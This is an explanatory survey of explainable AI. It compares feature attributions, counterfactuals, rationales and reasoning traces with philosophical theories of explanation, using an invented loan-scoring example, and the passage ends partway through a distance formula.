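# What makes a good explanation of an AI system: quality, selection and audience

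## Explanations of AI systems: forms, terms and a worked case

An explanation of an AI system is information that helps a person understand why the system produced an output, or how it behaves in general. The output may be a credit score, a diagnosis or a paragraph of text. The person who receives the explanation, called the explainee, may be someone the output affects, a professional deciding whether to act on it, or an engineer or regulator checking the system. Research on such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Most of it concerns machine learning, where a computer sets a model's internal values by training on data, instead of a person writing the rules. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that such a model can contain millions of interdependent variables, which are extremely hard to convey to a layperson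 in a form they can reason with. Any explanation short enough to read therefore leaves out nearly all of this detail, so someone has to choose what to include.

### An invented loan decision

The following case is invented, and small enough that a reader can check every explanation of it by hand. A bank's system gives each loan applicant a score:

score = 2 × income (in £10,000s) − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years in current job

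The bank approves a loan at 6 points or more. One applicant earns £30,000, has missed one payment and has spent two years in her job. Her score is 6 − 3 + 2 = 5, so the bank refuses the loan. The average applicant, in round figures, earns £40,000, has missed no payments and has spent four years in the job, for a score of 8 − 0 + 4 = 12.

An explainee might want to understand this one refusal or how the bank's system treats applicants in general. Researchers call an explanation of a single output local and an explanation of general behaviour global. Here the formula is a complete global explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but that this no longer holds when the model is too complex to follow. A local explanation is easier to give, but it is not a substitute for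 a global one, because a feature that matters greatly for one applicant may hardly matter across the whole population. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, link local explanations to deciding whether to act on a particular prediction, and global explanations to deciding whether to use a model at all.

### Explaining an output and justifying it

People often confuse why the system refused the applicant with why the refusal was right. The system refused her because she scored 5 against a threshold of 6, and her income, missed payment and short time in the job kept her score low. A justification gives reasons why the refusal was right, such as evidence that borrowers who have missed a payment default more often. That evidence is about borrowers and is not part of the formula.

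In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) follows earlier work by Biran and Cotton in distinguishing between justifying a decision and explaining it. A justification tells people why a decision is good, but doesn't necessarily describe the process that led to it. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) apply the same distinction to credit in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*. "Why did the system deny me credit?" is a different question from "Why am I not credit-worthy?", and they observe that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble distinguishing the two.

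Someone can explain an output without justifying it, or the reverse. If the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, the explanation is still true, since the system did subtract three points, but the refusal is wrong. If a loan officer defends the refusal by pointing to the applicant's high rent, that may be a sound reason for caution, but the formula has no term for rent, so the officer has justified the refusal without explaining it. Explanations can help people catch wrong outputs only indirectly, by mentioning something the explainee can recognise as false or irrelevant, such as a payment the applicant never missed.

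### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 70.6% reported using feature attributions, and between them they named 16 different techniques.

One of the best known is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee built on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the average prediction, which in the loan case is 12. It then brings in the applicant's features one at a time and records how far each moves the prediction. For a linear formula with independent features, the result reduces to the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average:

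| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£10,000s) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 |
| Missed payments | −3 | 1 | 0 | −3 × (1 − 0) = −3 |
| Years in job | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 × (2 − 4) = −2 |

The attributions account for the whole difference between the average applicant and this one: 12 − 2 − 3 − 2 = 5. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only one way of assigning attributions has this property and meets two other conditions. A feature that is missing from the input must get zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, its attribution must not fall.

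The order in which features are changed makes no difference to their attributions in the loan formula, but it does in most models. Suppose the bank also took 2 points off anyone who had both missed a payment and spent less than three years in the job. If the calculation moves from the average applicant to this one by changing one feature at a time, the extra loss is attributed to whichever of these two features changes second. SHAP averages over every possible order, so it attributes one point of the loss to each.

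To explain how a classifier labelled a document, LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the document with words deleted at random, runs the classifier on each, and counts the copies closest to the original more heavily. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, using only a handful of words, and the weights in that model are the explanation. LIME needs no access to the classifier's internals. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one output was based on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Readers know that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, so the explanation revealed a fault that they could not see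 from the accuracy figure.

For images, the usual form of explanation is a saliency map, which shows which pixels the output depends on. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of a class score, such as the network's score for "dog", with respect to each pixel. This derivative measures how sharply the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Pixels with large derivatives appear bright on the map.

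The same calculation on the loan formula returns its weights, which are 2, −3 and 1. By this measure a year in the job counts half as much as £10,000 of income, whereas SHAP gave both features −2. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things. The derivative measures how much the score changes per unit of a feature, for any applicant, while SHAP measures how far this applicant's value moves her score from the average. Her income is £10,000 below average, and her time in the job is two years below average. An applicant would rank her problems differently depending on which set of numbers she saw, and she couldn't tell this from the numbers alone.

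### Counterfactuals and examples

A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues proposed the form for automated decisions. In their example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it had the income been £45,000. (In the invented case, £35,000 would have been enough.) Their general definition pairs the values that led to the system's score with different values that would have led to another score, everything else held constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though they add that several different counterfactuals may help more than the nearest one, since some features are harder for a person to change than others. They contrast this form with explanations that try to convey a system's internal logic. A counterfactual describes only how the decision depends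 on outside facts, so a bank can give one without disclosing its model.

Example-based explanations show the explainee other cases. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) reviews the main kinds. The bank might show the applicant the case of a similar past applicant whom it also refused. Developers can look for the training examples that most influenced a model, or pick out prototypes, which are cases that typify a whole class. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that highlights passages in a language model's answer that occur word for word in the model's training data, and links each to its source document. People find examples natural, but they still have to interpret them. Poché and colleagues note that someone who sees two red, round objects may suppose that the colour makes them similar, when the model has matched them on shape.

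### Rationales and reasoning traces

A rationale gives reasons for an output in ordinary language, usually after the output is fixed. For the loan, it might read, "The missed payment and short employment history suggest a risk of default." Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, introduced rationales for autonomous systems to explain a machine's behaviour as if a person had performed it. They recorded people thinking aloud while playing the video game Frogger, then used the recordings to train a translation network that turned a game-playing program's internal states and actions into similar sentences. People found these more satisfying than the alternatives.

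Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write rationales without any such apparatus. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) use the term self-explanations for what these models write about their own outputs. They argue that people making decisions should treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh, not as accounts of how the model reached its conclusion. On that view, a rationale is closer to a justification than to an explanation, even when it answers the question "why did you say that?" Language models can also produce the other forms of explanation in words. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), for example, researchers asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction about it would change.

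A reasoning trace, usually called chain-of-thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes out the calculation of the third side, 13 cm, then adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. Unlike a rationale, the trace comes before the answer and can help to produce it.

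However, developers did not design the reasoning trace for explainees. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the developers of models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded correct answers and proper format during training, without directly considering the content of the trace. As a result, traces can be hard to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared the effects of training four language models on several kinds of trace. Traces from DeepSeek's R1 model produced the most accurate models on a question-answering benchmark, but human participants rated those traces the least interpretable and the most tiring to read. Presentation can help to some extent. In a controlled study, *ReTrace* (2025) found that people understood a model's reasoning more accurately, and with less perceived effort, from interactive diagrams than from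 the raw text.

Many researchers nevertheless use traces as explanations. Barez and colleagues estimated that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought base a method or a safety argument on the disputed assumption that the trace accurately describes the model's reasoning.

### How the question of a good explanation arose

Researchers worked on explanation long before machine learning dominated AI. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. Some of these systems could explain their conclusions, and MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, had a substantial explanation component. Explanation was comparatively easy because a program could restate the rule it had just applied. In an example that Wachter and colleagues reproduce, a system advises cutting taxes and explains that a tax cut requires high inflation and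 a trade deficit, both of which are present.

Research on explaining expert systems declined as the systems themselves fell out of favour. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) calls the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "Explainability Winter". Interest returned in the mid-2010s with machine learning, because developers often could not tell how their systems worked. In 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched a funding programme called XAI, and the European Union adopted its data protection regulation, the GDPR. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) says the GDPR made explanation a matter of legal compliance, but Wachter and colleagues deny that it contains a legally binding right to an explanation.

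The revived field produced methods quickly, but Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, objected to how researchers judged them. He wrote that most relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although philosophers and psychologists had studied the question for decades. The people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation of it is useful to others. His 2019 review surveyed more than 250 social science publications and presented a selection of them. It focused on everyday explanations of why a particular event or decision occurred and mostly left out scientific explanation.

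Miller drew four main findings from this literature. People want contrastive explanations, which say why one thing happened rather than another, though they often don't state the other outcome, which he calls the foil. They expect one or two causes out of a possibly endless number, and cognitive biases influence which ones they pick. Citing causes is more effective than citing probabilities, since a statistical generalisation seldom satisfies people without a causal explanation behind it. Finally, explanation is a social transfer of knowledge, which explainers fit to what they think the other person already believes.

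All of this describes how people explain things to one another, and applying it to AI assumes that they want the same from machines. Miller bases this assumption on research suggesting that people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect the kind of explanations people give each other. Mueller and colleagues, who set out to answer the question "What makes for a good explanation?" in their review for the DARPA programme, are more guarded about the psychology. They found a list of hypotheses, many with experimental support, but no comprehensive theory. They also caution that most of the experiments used schoolchildren or college students working on simplified problems, and that researchers often generalise from these to how people understand complex computer systems.

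Reviewers still have not settled what makes a good explanation. Martens and colleagues call the problem ill-defined, because a good explanation depends on its audience, purpose and circumstances, and because one output can have several satisfactory explanations. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) reports no clear consensus in medical AI on what makes an explanation good or useful. Afroogh and colleagues find that researchers disagree about whom explanations are for and how to measure their success. They conclude that the field should stop trying to explain opaque models after the fact and instead verify their outputs.

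Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to measure the neglect by having a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a study with users. These figures are approximate, since the team checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The team also surveyed 34 people who had worked with explanation methods, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

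## What philosophers count as an explanation

Since the 1940s philosophers have tried to say what separates an explanation from an accurate description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which can describe a species correctly without explaining anything about it. Most of the accounts below come from the philosophy of science, but their proponents also meant them to cover many everyday explanations, so it is reasonable to apply them to a refused loan.

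### Deduction from laws

The modern debate began with Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), which held that to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and the particular conditions in which it happened. These premises must be true and testable by experiment or observation, and the deduction must need at least one of the general laws. For example, if someone plunges a thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Both the drop and the rise follow from the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about the thermometer.

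The account is attractive largely because it ties explanation to prediction. Anyone who knew the premises beforehand could have predicted the event, and Hempel and Oppenheim thought explanation matters to science because it helps people anticipate and control what happens. By this standard, "a tyre blew out" only partly explains why a car overturned, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

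The loan decision fits the pattern because the refusal follows from its premises, which are the bank's formula, the threshold of 6 and the applicant's three figures. The formula is an odd sort of law, since the bank could change it at any time. But biology and economics also rely on generalisations with exceptions or a narrow scope, and philosophers disagree about whether those are laws.

The best-known counterexample is a flagpole. One can deduce the length of its shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, and the deduction seems to explain the shadow. One can also deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The loan formula also works backwards. If the score is 5, with one missed payment and two years in the job, then 2 × income must be 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, so the applicant earns £30,000. The deduction is sound,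 but the score doesn't explain why she earns that much.

Wesley Salmon pointed out a different fault, which is that a conclusion can follow from true premises that include an irrelevant fact. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so John Jones does not become pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Likewise, the bank refuses everyone who applies on a Tuesday with a score below 6. If the applicant applied on a Tuesday, her refusal follows from that generalisation, although the day made no difference.

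### Statistical relevance and causes

Hempel held that an explanation is an argument, as Salmon observes in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*. Salmon came to think this was Hempel's mistake, because an irrelevant premise ruins an explanation without weakening the argument. In 1971 he proposed that an explanation should instead collect the facts that make a statistical difference to the outcome. Within a population A, a property C is relevant to an outcome B if P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A). Birth control pills are therefore relevant to pregnancy among women but not among men, who have no chance of pregnancy whether or not they take them.

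To explain an outcome in this way, one divides the population into groups with different probabilities of the outcome, until no further property would split any group. One then gives the probability for each group and identifies the group the case belongs to. The bank refuses everyone who scores below 6 and nobody else, so there are only two groups. The explanation correctly leaves out the day of the week, but unfortunately it also leaves out the missed payment, because everyone below the threshold is in the same group however they got there.

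Salmon's proposal works better for chance events. Hempel had later allowed explanations based on statistical laws, but only if they made the outcome highly probable, a condition Salmon dropped. The difference matters for language models, which usually pick each word at random from many candidates with different probabilities. A word that had a 10% chance of appearing has no explanation by Hempel's standard, but Salmon would say that the facts that fixed the probabilities explain it. He accepted that those facts would have explained any other word just as well.

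However, statistics often cannot show what causes what. Suppose a bank's records show that rent arrears, missed payments and refusals tend to occur together, but that among people with the same number of missed payments, those in arrears are refused no more often than the rest. Arrears may lead people to miss payments, which lead to refusals. Or missed payments may bring penalty charges that put people into arrears, and separately lead to refusals. The records would look the same either way, but arrears help to cause refusals only in the first case.

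By 1984 Salmon had turned to causes, arguing that we explain an event by tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process is one that can carry a mark, as a baseball carries a scuff through the air. This solves the flagpole problem, because the pole helps to cause the shadow and not the reverse. The standard objection, raised by Christopher Hitchcock, is that a billiard ball struck by a cue carries away both momentum and a smear of chalk, and Salmon's account doesn't explain why only the momentum matters to the next collision. Similarly, the electrical signals in the bank's computer carry both the applicant's name and her income, and tracing them all would not show that only the income affects her score. In 1997 Salmon conceded that he needed statistical relevance as well as causal processes, but he did not work out how to combine them.

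David Lewis asked for much less in *Causal Explanation*. He held that anyone who gives some information about an event's causal history has explained it. A car crash may result from an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each with causes of its own. People who cite different causes don't contradict each other, since they are only picking out the parts of this history that interest them. The information can also be negative. Saying it was just coincidence helps explain why a CIA man was present when a statesman dropped dead, because it rules out a plot. Similarly, a bank that truthfully tells an applicant that her religion played no part has explained something about why it refused her.

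The hardest cases for Lewis are explanations that seem to cite no cause. In one, a collapsing star stops shrinking because the laws of quantum physics allow no denser state, although nothing pushes back against the collapse. Lewis replied that this is still information about causes, because it tells us that the stopping had no causes beyond those of the collapse itself. The reply is consistent, but it shows how little his definition excludes. He even accepted that "opium has a dormitive virtue" gives a little information about why a patient fell asleep. His definition therefore does little to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, a question he dealt with separately.

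### Interventions

On James Woodward's account, an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if the causes had been different. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) describe an explanation as giving the values of some variables X₁ to Xₙ, a generalisation Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), and the resulting value of Y. The generalisation need not be a law and may have exceptions, but it must continue to hold under at least some interventions that change the X variables and, through them, Y. An intervention is an idealised experiment that affects Y only through the X variables.

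The loan formula has this form. With another £10,000 of income, the applicant would have scored 7 and the bank would have approved the loan. The account also handles both counterexamples to deduction. If a clerk replaced her score of 5 with a 7, she would still earn £30,000, so her score doesn't explain her income. If she had applied on a Wednesday, the bank would still have refused her, so the day doesn't explain the refusal.

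Hitchcock and Woodward add that some explanations are deeper than others. Galileo's law gives the time an object takes to fall from a given height, but it holds only near the surface of the Earth. Newton's laws also show how that time depends on the planet's mass and radius, so they still hold when those change. By the same reasoning, an account of how the bank's weights depended on its past lending would explain the refusal more deeply than the formula does.

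Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that the early versions of this account give no reason to think that a high-level explanation is ever better than one at the level of physics. They allow biologists and economists to explain things without mentioning particles, but only because high-level variables also support answers to what-if questions. For neural networks, the corresponding question is whether a short explanation can ever be better than the full calculation.

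### Unification

Philip Kitcher held that people understand the world better when they can derive many facts from a few patterns of argument. The patterns must also limit what can be filled into them, or a single empty pattern would fit every fact. Newton's theory is the classic example because it explained the motions of the planets and of objects on Earth with the same laws.

Kitcher used this idea to deal with the flagpole. People already explain the sizes of poles, mountains and animals by how these things came into being and what happened to them afterwards. Deriving sizes from shadows as well would add a pattern but no new conclusions, and using only shadows would lose many conclusions, because many objects don't cast one. The same argument applies to the applicant's Tuesday, because the bank's formula covers every application with one pattern, while a separate rule for each day would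 need several patterns to reach the same results.

The standard counterexample to Kitcher's unification account comes from Eric Barnes. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to calculate the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones. Both calculations use the same laws and the same kinds of premises, so they are equally unified, but only the calculation from present to future seems explanatory. One could answer that fundamental physics has no preferred direction in time. Kitcher can't easily say this, because he claimed that unification would yield people's ordinary judgements about causes.

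### Questions and context

In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The context in which someone asks the question fixes both the alternatives they have in mind and the kind of information that would be relevant. He thought the discussion had gone wrong from the start by leaving out this context and treating explanation as a relation between only a theory and a fact. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know what bent it, or what purpose its shape serves in the power station. Similarly, an applicant who asks why the bank refused her probably wants to know which facts counted against her, while an auditor who asks the same question may want to know why the bank penalises missed payments at all.

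For van Fraassen, an answer is better if it is likely to be true, it favours what happened over the alternatives, and no other answer makes it irrelevant. He illustrates the last condition with a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admitted both at about the same rate. Women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. If the university rejected Janet, the fact that she is a woman seems to help explain why, but it becomes irrelevant once we know which department she applied to.

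Van Fraassen also tells a story about a tower whose owner designed it to cast a shadow of a certain length, so that in this context the shadow seems to explain the height. Kitcher and Salmon replied that the owner's wish for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. They also objected more generally that if context can make any relation relevant, an astrologer could define "astral influence" and explain the time of someone's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen could answer that current science recognises no such influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this answer gives no guidance when scientists agree that a theory is true but dispute whether it explains something. Explainable AI has disputes of this kind, in which people accept the same facts about a network but disagree about which ones explain its output. *What Are the Pragmatics of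 Explanation?* (2020) also rejects the view that context fixes both what is relevant and which alternatives are in play.

### A full listing of the weights

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) tell the story of Lucie, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. SmartCredit is a neural network with ten layers of 128 units called neurons. Each neuron performs a calculation on numbers from the previous layer and passes on the result. Each of the about 150,000 connections between neurons has a weight, which sets how much one neuron's result counts in the next neuron's calculation.

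The bank shows Lucie a diagram with all the weights, then the 100,000 or so numbers that describe her, and finally the whole calculation, which produces 550. She points to a number in the middle, 13,483, and asks how it relates to her creditworthiness. The bank answers that it means nothing by itself. She still doesn't know whether the problem was her income, some late credit card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter.

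Lucie has everything that Hempel and Oppenheim require of an explanation. The weights, the inputs and the rules of calculation are true, and 550 follows from them. With enough time and paper, she could have predicted it. But she learns little from the listing, as would most people, and a listing for a large language model would contain billions of weights. A full listing of weights can still explain a result. The invented bank's formula is one, and the applicant can see from its three numbers that she would have got the loan with a clean payment record.

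Hempel knew that an explanation might leave its audience no wiser, but he wanted a concept of explanation that, like mathematical proof, doesn't depend on who is reading. On his view, Lucie has been given an explanation even though she can't follow it. Tuckey, Russo and Broda (2020), in *A general framework for scientifically inspired explanations in AI*, designed a system that gives scientific explanations of this kind. It treats a network's output as a physical event and explains a neuron's activity by the neurons that feed into it, or by the equation that produced it. They acknowledge that such answers don't help a user trust the result.

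Under Salmon's statistical account, SmartCredit's weights can't make a statistical difference to which applicants get a low score, because they are the same for everyone. Only the inputs differ. But if the bank grouped applicants by all 100,000 inputs, almost every applicant would be in a group of one, and its records couldn't show which inputs mattered. Under Salmon's later account, however, Lucie has watched something close to an ideal explanation, since she has followed the process from beginning to end.

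The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with an expanding gas. Nobody can follow all of its 6 × 10²³ molecules, and even a complete record of their paths wouldn't show that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same final pressure. A description in terms of pressure, volume and temperature makes this clear. The record of Lucie's calculation likewise doesn't show which other applicants would also have scored 550, or what would have raised her score.

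Woodward's account treats this kind of information as explanatory, but it doesn't clearly count against the listing. Anyone with the weights and a computer can change Lucie's income and recalculate her score. The listing therefore contains the answer to every what-if question about her inputs, including many that a short summary would get wrong. Franklin-Hall's objection applies because Woodward's account gives no reason to prefer the summary. Kitcher's account gives a mixed result. The same few rules of calculation produce every score, so the listing unifies them well, but Kitcher also wanted to reduce the number of facts people must accept without explanation, and the listing leaves about 150,000 of them.

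Lewis and van Fraassen can say most directly what went wrong. Lewis lists several ways true information can fail as an explanation. The recipient may get more than he can handle, a jumble, or a part of the causal history that doesn't interest him. All of these happened to Lucie. Van Fraassen would say that she asked which facts about her lowered her score, and that the bank didn't answer. But Lewis regards the complete causal history as an ideal that real explanations approach, so he would consider the listing excellent information that was badly delivered. Van Fraassen would see no merit in it as an explanation until someone asks a question it answers.

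### Simplified models as explanations

Since people can't make sense of the weights, researchers often explain a neural network with a simpler model that approximates it. LIME, for example, fits a small linear model around one output. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, argue that these approximations resemble scientific models more than everyday explanations. Newton's physics is accurate enough for most engineering, but it fails at very high speeds and very small scales. Physicists know where it fails, so they can use it safely. A layperson who receives an approximation of a credit model usually doesn't know where it fails and may take it for a description of how the credit model works.

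To see the danger in the loan case, suppose again that the bank takes 2 points off anyone who has both missed a payment and spent less than three years in the job. The applicant's score falls to 3. A linear model fitted very close to her case would correctly count each extra year in the job as 1 point, so she would conclude that she needs three more years to reach 6. But one more year would be enough, because it would add a point and remove the 2-point deduction.

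Mittelstadt and colleagues also point out that an approximation depends on choices that its recipient may never hear about. To measure how much a salary contributed to a decision, a researcher has to compare it with another salary, and there is no obvious one to choose. SHAP gave the applicant's income −2 only because the average applicant earned £40,000. Compared with £20,000, the same income would count as +2. They argue, based on Miller's review, that people who ask for everyday explanations want something other than a model. For people affected by a decision, they favour counterfactual explanations, because a computer can calculate these exactly without building an approximation.

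An approximation can still be an explanation. By the standard Hitchcock and Woodward set out sixteen years earlier, Newton's laws explain the motion of slow objects although they fail near the speed of light. Even a rough equation relating a plant's height to water and fertiliser explains a little, if it gives approximately the right answer when a gardener changes the amounts somewhat. Biologists explain the frequencies of gene combinations with the Hardy–Weinberg law, which assumes no migration, mutation or natural selection. Likewise, the linear model of the loan explains the applicant's score as long as she has spent less than three years in the job. It is a shallow explanation, and it becomes misleading only when she applies it outside that range.

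Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that approximations have explanatory power when the recipients understand their limits, and that experts can use them to answer what-if questions for themselves. They therefore contrast models and explanations too sharply, but their criticism of practice still holds. They found that researchers generally avoided testing their approximations or working out where they are accurate, which leaves the approximations without a stated domain in which they can explain.

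### Quality in the explanation or in its use

Philosophers disagree about whether how good an explanation is depends partly on facts about its audience, such as whether an applicant knows the range in which an approximation of the system holds. The range itself depends only on the approximation and the system.

Hempel, Salmon and Kitcher looked for a core of explanation that does not depend on the audience. Van Fraassen compared being an explanation to being a daughter, since a woman is a daughter only in relation to someone else. Lewis agreed that people can explain well or badly, but he thought the same faults could spoil a description of Melbourne's trams, so they were not specific to explanation. He also warned against judging an explanation by whether it pleases the listener. Falsely blaming the CIA for an event does not improve an explanation, even if the listener hoped to hear it.

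In one compromise, the person chooses the question, and the way the system works determines the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that traditional theories can easily accept this much dependence on people's interests. The applicant decides whether to ask about her own record or the bank's policy, and the formula determines which answers are true. But this doesn't fully resolve Lucie's case. Even if she asked only how SmartCredit arrived at 550, the listing would be a true and complete answer that she still couldn't use, whereas three weights are enough for the other applicant. If quality belongs to the explanation alone, Lucie's explanation is as good as the other applicant's, and only her grasp of it falls short. If quality depends on the person and the question, the listing can be a bad explanation for Lucie and a good one for an engineer with software to query it, but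 then nobody can grade an explanation without first saying who it is for and what they asked.

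## Contrast: explaining why this happened rather than that

An applicant who asks why the bank refused her may mean "why did it refuse me rather than approve me?" or "why did it refuse me when it approved my neighbour?" The alternative she has in mind is called the foil. Van Fraassen included these alternatives in his general account of explanation, and other philosophers have tried to work out how the foil determines which answers are good.

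### How the foil changes the answer

*Making a Difference*, by the philosopher Peter Lipton, begins with a famine in India. A peasant explains it by the drought, while a World Health Organization official explains it by the government's failure to store enough food. Both are right about the causes, but they compare the famine with different alternatives, or foils. The peasant wants to know why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official wants to know why there is one in India rather than in other countries, some of which also had a drought.

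People often leave the foil unstated and get an answer to a different question. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, repeats a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

A foil also makes the answer shorter. If someone asks why a program labelled a picture as a crow, the answer could mention its beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. If they ask why it chose "crow" rather than "magpie", they already know that the picture shows a bird, so the answer needs only what separates the two species, such as the magpie's white markings. In his earlier review, Miller links foils to evidence that people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected. The foil is then what the person expected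 to happen, and an explainer can use it to see what that person has not understood.

### Lipton's difference condition

According to Lipton, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the actual events in which Q failed to happen. In his example, Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones has paresis. If both men had syphilis, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis, but it doesn't explain the difference between them.

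Lewis had proposed a similar test, in which an explanation of why P happened rather than Q cites part of the history of P that would not have been part of the history of Q if Q had happened. In his example, he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends doesn't explain the choice, because it would equally have helped bring him to Oxford. Lipton objected that the test gives the wrong result if Oxford invited him too. The Monash invitation would still pass, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Melbourne. Under the difference condition, the Monash invitation explains the choice only if Oxford did not invite him.

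Lipton admitted that his condition was too simple. He had no principled definition of a counterpart. For example, Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that has nothing to do with why he didn't go to Oxford. The condition works best with two actual cases to compare. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer in which the temperature did not rise.

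### Foils for one event and foils from another

Miller restated the condition with structural causal models, in which functions calculate some variables from others. In the loan case, income, missed payments and years in the job determine the score, and the score determines the decision. The model represents what causes the system's output, which may differ from what causes things in the world. For example, a program may label an animal a spider because it has eight legs, although having eight legs is not what makes it a spider.

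Miller distinguishes counterfactual questions from bi-factual ones. In a counterfactual question, the foil is something that could have happened in the same case but didn't, such as the bank approving this applicant. In a bi-factual question, the foil, which Miller calls a surrogate, is something that did happen in another case, such as the bank approving her neighbour.

For both kinds, the answer is a pair of values for the same variables. The first value helped cause the fact, the second would cause or did cause the foil, and the two must differ. In Miller's example, a program classifies small animals by their features, and someone asks why it labelled a picture as a bee rather than a fly. In his simplified table, both have six legs and five eyes, so the answer leaves these features out. The answer is that the animal has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has two wings and no stinger.

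Suppose the applicant's neighbour also earns £30,000, has missed no payments and has spent one year in his job. His score is 6 − 0 + 1 = 7, so the bank approves his loan. Their incomes are the same, so income can't explain the difference. Their years in the job differ, but the neighbour's year did not cause his approval, since without it he would have scored 6 and still been approved. That leaves the missed payment, and Miller's definition gives the pair "one missed payment, no missed payments".

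Different surrogates give different correct answers. A colleague with the applicant's income and one missed payment, but four years in the job, would also score 7. If we compare the applicant with this colleague, the applicant's short time in the job explains the refusal and the missed payment does not.

Lipton suggests that people use surrogates because "what if it hadn't happened?" is too vague. The bank could have approved the applicant in many different situations. When she asks about the neighbour, she is really asking about herself, while keeping fixed everything the two have in common, even if she doesn't know what that is. Miller found no AI research on explanations that compare two actual cases, although he cites a study in which some intensive-care clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

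### Finding the nearest change

When the foil is approval of this applicant, many imagined versions of her application would lead to it. Wachter and colleagues narrow these down by looking for the version closest to her real one. They search for the altered inputs x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual inputs, which are an income of 3 (in £10,000s), one missed payment and two years in the job. The function f is the bank's scoring formula, so f(x′) is the score for the altered inputs, and y′ is the target score of 6. The squared term grows as the new score moves away from the target. The distance d(x, x′) measures how far the altered inputs are from the real ones. The number λ sets how much missing the target counts compared with distance, and the search raises it in steps until the new score is close enough to the target. The search changes only the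 inputs and keeps the model's weights fixed, unlike training, which adjusts the weights to fit the data.

To compare changes in different features, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's spread and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

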